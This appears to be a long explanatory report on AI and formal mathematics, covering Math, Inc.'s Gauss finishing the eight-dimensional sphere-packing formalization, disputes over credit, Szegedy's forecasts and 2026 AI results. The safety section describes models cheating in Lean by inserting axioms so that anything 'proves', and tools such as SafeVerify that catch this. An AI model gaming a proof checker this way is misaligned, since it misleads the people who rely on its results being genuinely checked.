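The eight-dimensional proof surprised the team whose project it completed. Math, Inc. had contacted them in autumn 2025 and shown that Gauss could fill 30 gaps in their code. The company contributed some of the results, then stopped communicating. On 30 January 2026 Han met Hariharan and asked for help with 24 dimensions. Hariharan suggested finishing eight first, and Han told him that Gauss had already done it, according to the team's own account, The Sphere Packing Project.

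Hariharan's team had put almost two years into the project and had planned to base a student's thesis on part of it. Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, directs an institute that promotes computer-aided mathematics. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026), he repeated a colleague's term for what had happened, "drive-by proving". He worried that Math, Inc. would take credit for the work of early-career researchers, and even more that it would declare the project finished. Nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem, so he considered the formal proof on its own "close to worthless". The team had wanted to understand the mathematics better and build a library for later projects.

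Poiroux told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*) that Math, Inc. was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time. He said the company then tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and did not expect Gauss to complete it. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said, and he promised more care in future. The company announced the result jointly with the team, credited the team's blueprint and code, and agreed to help improve what Gauss had written.

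The code did need improving. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long, and separate proofs of facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss also repeated arguments that a person would have turned into one reusable lemma, and re-proved some results already in Lean's library. Cutting the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it. Lean users had made similar complaints about the code for the prime number theorem. Filippo Nuccio searched it for the two Lean keywords that people use to organize new concepts and found neither. Another user thought better instructions would fix this, since coding models write more organized software when given a project's standards.

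The complaint about reuse may not last. In September 2025, Rute doubted that Gauss's approach could scale to Fermat's Last Theorem yet, because the proof needs far more new definitions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, later formalized that proof in 11 days and 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, had written in 2025 that he would be "elated" if Math, Inc. finished before him. He has since concluded that code like Claude's is "robust enough to be built upon".

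Even with better code, the question of credit would remain. In May 2026 the mathematician Patrick Massot wrote that AI companies, and Math, Inc. in particular, would turn formalization into a "giant radioactive wasteland", and he advised young people to choose less prominent projects. Baez (2026) quoted him in *AI and formalization* and suggested that influential mathematicians should reward understanding. A student who spends two years on a formalization needs to know that the work will still count if a company finishes it in a week. Math, Inc.'s promise of cooperation helps one team but doesn't bind other companies.

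### Can checked proofs make AI safer?

In his September 2025 interview on "verifiable superintelligence", Szegedy also described formal reasoning as a route to safer AI. Today's language models reason informally, so their arguments may contain errors or be manipulated. A formal system can show that each step is correct. According to TWIML AI's summary, Szegedy also expects formalization to supply reliable training data for models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields.

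The sphere-packing project shows why the first argument is attractive. Hariharan's team didn't have to follow tens of thousands of lines of reasoning to establish that Gauss had proved the theorem. They checked that Gauss had not changed their definitions, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that no code seemed to interfere with the check. They also ran the proof through a separate checker. People had written the key definitions, each only a few lines long, so a mathematician could read them and confirm that the theorem was the intended one.

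A model can cheat by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, because the right axiom lets it "prove" anything. Szegedy himself had mentioned GPT-5's tendency to insert axioms into Lean code, according to Matthew Ballard, one of the Lean users who discussed Gauss. A tool called SafeVerify can catch this by checking which axioms a proof uses. It also checks whether earlier code has changed the meaning of the theorem.

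Checking that a formal statement expresses what people want is much harder. Rute gave the example of entering 1/2 < 1 in Lean without specifying the kind of number. Lean defaults to natural numbers and rounds the division down, so it proves that 0 < 1, which is true but has nothing to do with one half. Rute asked whether Gauss could build on such a mistake. Poiroux replied that this had happened a few times, that Gauss sometimes skipped the faulty lemmas and sometimes used them, and that people had checked the critical statements by hand.

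A badly stated lemma does little harm in mathematics if the final theorem is stated correctly, because Lean still checks the whole proof. In AI safety, the final statement is often the difficult part. Engineers can state exactly what it means for a program never to read outside its own memory, but nobody has an equally exact definition of honest advice, or of a plan that the people it affects would accept. A proof about a physical machine also depends on assumptions about the world. For example, a theorem that assumes correct sensor readings no longer applies if a robot's sensor fails.

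Szegedy's argument is therefore convincing for mathematics and for software with precise requirements, where formal checking would let people use results from an AI they don't trust. It is much weaker for most other tasks. His point about training data is mainly a reason to think formal mathematics will make AI more capable. A model that learned to reason from checked proofs could still pursue a harmful goal, and might do so more competently.

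Wu does not seem to have made a similar public argument about safety, and his work with Szegedy on formal proof is not evidence that he agrees with this one. At xAI, Ba led the safety efforts, according to Nolan, while Wu led the reasoning team.

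## What did Szegedy predict for 2029, and has it come true?

Szegedy made his forecast more than once, and the versions differ. In the introduction to his July 2019 draft, he wrote that machines would surpass people in general reasoning "in the next decade", and that the best way to get there was to build a superhuman mathematician. In the draft's conclusions, he promised only a human-level reasoner, which "could lead to" superhuman mathematicians and programmers.

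The New York Times reported a narrower version in July 2023. According to the newspaper, Szegedy predicted in 2019 that a computer would match the problem solving of the best mathematicians within ten years, and in 2022 he brought the date forward to 2026. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) recalls Szegedy arguing in 2020 that because computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at go in the 2010s, they should overtake them at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues took this for a joke, since it extrapolated from two data points. *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021), an earlier paper by Yang-Hui He, reports Szegedy's prediction that computers would beat people at finding new theorems as well as proving them.

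Szegedy does not seem to have bet money on any of these dates. He made a public prediction with no opponent or written terms, so nobody had to define success. In the Times's version, a machine must solve problems as well as the best people, while the standard in the 2019 draft is reasoning that well in "most established domains" of mathematics. The automatic mathematician of 2021 would also have to form its own theories and conjectures, though that was the team's goal rather than part of the forecast.

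### How the forecast looked at the time

Most AI researchers expected a much longer wait. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at every task. The median estimate for a 50% chance was in the 2060s. Szegedy cited the survey in his draft as an example of the view he opposed, and he and Rabe cited it again in 2021. Outperforming people at everything is a higher bar than matching mathematicians, but it is fairly close to the "general reasoning" of the draft.

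The string theorist Michael Douglas objected more specifically in a talk at MIT. In *How will we do mathematics in 2030?*, Douglas (2020) mentioned a "very interesting manifesto" by a Google researcher, evidently Szegedy, but thought it premature to expect computers to solve mathematics in ten years. He thought a single step of mathematical reasoning was no simpler than a step of everyday reasoning, and computers could not yet reliably answer general questions about plane tickets.

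Douglas added that mathematics would suit computers very well once they could reason in general. Everyday arguments are so uncertain that a lawyer who sees three steps ahead is doing well. Mathematical steps are either valid or not, so a machine that gets them right can chain tens of thousands together. He described what happened well, but it took less time than he expected.

### Solving problems as well as the best people

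In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad recalls telling audiences as late as January 2026 that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. The results of 2025 were modest. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

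AI improved quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level questions from the research group Epoch AI. The best models scored about zero in April 2025, 10% in October 2025 and 90% by the summer of 2026. Yang-Hui He, who helped write the questions, concludes that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. That goes too far, because the answer to each question is a single number that its author already knew. On Epoch's newer set of 49 open problems, AI alone had solved five by the autumn, and people working with AI had solved another five. No one had solved any of the 49 before, so the low score doesn't show that people are better than AI.

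Three results from the second half of 2026 are stronger evidence, and people contributed something different to each.

The first came in July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the company's model Claude Fable had found. A polynomial map has a Jacobian determinant at each point, which measures how much the map stretches space nearby. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. According to Fortune (2026), the new map has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. A person can check this with ordinary algebra. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that it showed language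 models have the potential to become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had warned about.

In October, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, each involving at most three of them, and asks whether any assignment satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that for any method, the exponent must grow in proportion to *n*. OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic released its own. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. The main human contribution came afterwards, when researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

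Alpöge and Claude then proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis is that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

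Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. A result like this one, even with an expert's guidance, counts as matching the best people at solving problems. The Times's version of the forecast has therefore come true, three years ahead of the original date and just within the revised one.

### Reaching most of mathematics

In 2019 Szegedy was less sure about how much of mathematics a machine could cover. He noted that go players all learn much the same body of knowledge, whereas mathematics consists of many loosely connected fields, each with its own experts. He wrote that mastering all of them might be "much harder, if not impossible" for a machine. The 2026 results came from widely separated fields.

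| Month in 2026 | Result | Field | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Combinatorial geometry | GPT-5.4 |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Algebraic geometry | Claude Fable |
| August | First known non-sofic group | Group theory | Internal OpenAI model |
| August | Complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | Complex geometry | Internal Claude model |
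| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Fluid equations | Claude and OpenAI models |
| October | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Theoretical computer science | OpenAI and Claude models |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Number theory | Claude |

Yang-Hui He sees no pattern in which kinds of problem AI models solve. Combinatorics and number theory have received the most attention, but he attributes that to the people choosing the problems and to the ready-made lists available in those fields. The unit distance result also suggests that breadth is one of the models' strengths, since GPT-5.4 found it using methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in combinatorics did not normally use.

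On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers at once, addressing 372 open problems across mathematics. Some were worthy of a Fields Medal, according to He, and others were wrong. OpenAI had not checked all of them or translated all of them into Lean. The release shows that the models can work across many fields, but not how reliable they are in each, and nobody has published a field-by-field comparison with the best specialists. The draft's standard has therefore probably been met, but this is less certain than it is for the Times's standard.

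Another limit that Szegedy acknowledged in 2019 no longer holds. Automatic provers then found mostly short proofs, which he admitted was a reason for scepticism. As late as May 2026, Nature reported that current models could write proofs of three or four pages at most, though Google had better models in testing. The paper on the six-dimensional sphere, which came out three months later, ran to about 120 pages.

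### Research without people

Models can now do some research on their own. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that a language model can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. Models are less able to choose worthwhile questions. According to He, nearly all the major results of the summer began with a professional who knew what to ask and could recognize an answer. One exception was an Erdős problem that an amateur with school-level mathematics solved with AI.

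In 2023, Yang-Hui He and his colleagues proposed a test for the missing ability, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI has to produce a conjecture without human guidance. The conjecture must be precise, and hard and interesting enough that mathematicians go on to work on it. An unexpected wave-like pattern in data about elliptic curves came close to passing. It is called "murmurations" because its graph resembles a flock of starlings. Number theorists are still trying to explain it, but He's team had guided the discovery, so it failed the first condition.

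No major conjecture has yet passed. He also suggests the summer's solutions might satisfy the test's conditions, but they answered questions people had already asked, so they do not meet Kantor's challenge about the Poincaré conjecture. On the available evidence, the automatic mathematician of 2021 does not exist yet, and he is neutral about whether it will. He points out that solving open problems already takes creativity, and sees no reason enough such steps could not add up to a new field.

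Epoch AI found related weaknesses when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch studies AI rather than pure mathematics, so these results are weak evidence about theorem proving. They are stronger evidence against the broadest version of Szegedy's forecast, that machines would surpass people in general reasoning by 2029, which has not yet come true.

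In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, that AI would not be able to write papers at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030. That standard is somewhere between solving a given problem and building a theory. Litt gave AI only a 25% chance of meeting it, according to New Scientist (2026). Unlike Szegedy's forecast, the bet has a named opponent and written terms. A year later Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." He wrote this before any of the results in the table, so they did not change his mind.

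### Did it happen the way Szegedy proposed?

The closest large-scale test of his plan is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that is built around Lean and learns in a loop. Hubert and colleagues described it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

1. A language model translates about a million ordinary problems into Lean. It writes many versions of each, about 80 million statements in all.
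2. A second network tries to prove or disprove each statement, searching through possible proof steps much as AlphaZero searched through moves.
3. The network learns from the attempts that Lean accepts, by expert iteration.
4. When a problem is especially hard, the system generates many variants of it and trains on those before returning to the original.

The prover in Wu's 2022 experiment had been trained in much the same way, on 3,363 translated statements. AlphaProof used the method on a larger scale and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, the standard of a silver medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, which made sense because a proof of a mistranslated problem earns no points. AlphaProof also needed up to three days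 for some problems, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

A year later, models from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, without using Lean in the contest. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit. This is the strongest evidence against Szegedy's expectation that strong problem solving would emerge soon after successful autoformalization. General language models became good at solving Olympiad problems in prose first, which is closer to the order Douglas had suggested.

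Formal proof became important again in 2026. According to He, current systems consist of many agents that check one another's work and can use Lean. Developers also train them with verifiable rewards, as xAI did with Grok 4, and in mathematics the best verifier is Lean. He considers autoformalization, which he says only really began to work this year, one of the main reasons for the rapid progress. After finding the complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, Claude translated its whole 120-page proof into Lean. The translation persuaded mathematicians to accept the proof.

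Szegedy wanted one system that reads mathematics, proves theorems and formalizes them. His route also required the system to learn to reason from formal checking, and the evidence that this has happened is incomplete. In the case of the sphere, Lean checked the proof once it existed. AI companies have said little about how much formal proof they used to train their 2026 models. Until they say more, it is fair to credit Szegedy with predicting the date and the value of combining language and formal proof, but not with predicting how the systems would learn to reason. The embeddings and page images at the centre of his 2019 design played no visible part.

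### What is left for mathematicians

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medalists objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solving them had only ever been a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The Jacobian counterexample, for example, is a formula for a map that proves the conjecture false but doesn't explain why such maps exist. Fortune reported that mathematicians were left wanting the "why".

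Three weeks later, Szegedy (2026) answered such complaints in an essay, *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?*, which compares mathematicians to explorers on foot in a jungle. They climb rocks, or conjectures, mostly to test their tools and win the respect of other explorers. AI companies have now arrived in primitive aeroplanes and planted flags on the rocks. Szegedy agrees with the explorers that this is only a technical demonstration or publicity, and that most of the rocks were never very interesting. But he thinks they are wrong to assume that the planes will never reach the high mountains (the hardest problems) or map whole regions (build theories).

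In 2019 Szegedy expected people to move from solving puzzles to posing interesting questions and directing the machines. He no longer thinks those jobs will be left to people. He writes that sceptics who say AI cannot conjecture, theorize or explain are describing "last spring's models" and will be wrong within months. This is a new forecast, and the essay gives no example of a theory that AI has built. He thinks the old thrill "will be gone forever", but he expects people to keep doing mathematics for pleasure, as climbers still climb mountains that a helicopter could reach. He expects companies to use AI to search the field for profitable results.

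Etingof and Gerovitch see more work for professional mathematicians, whom they want to interpret what AI produces, repair the existing literature and maintain a shared understanding of the subject. Szegedy expects universities to change slowly but eventually reward different skills. Etingof and Gerovitch propose one such change now. Because a paper is no longer good evidence of its author's ability, they want departments to also consider talks, discussions and oral examinations when hiring.
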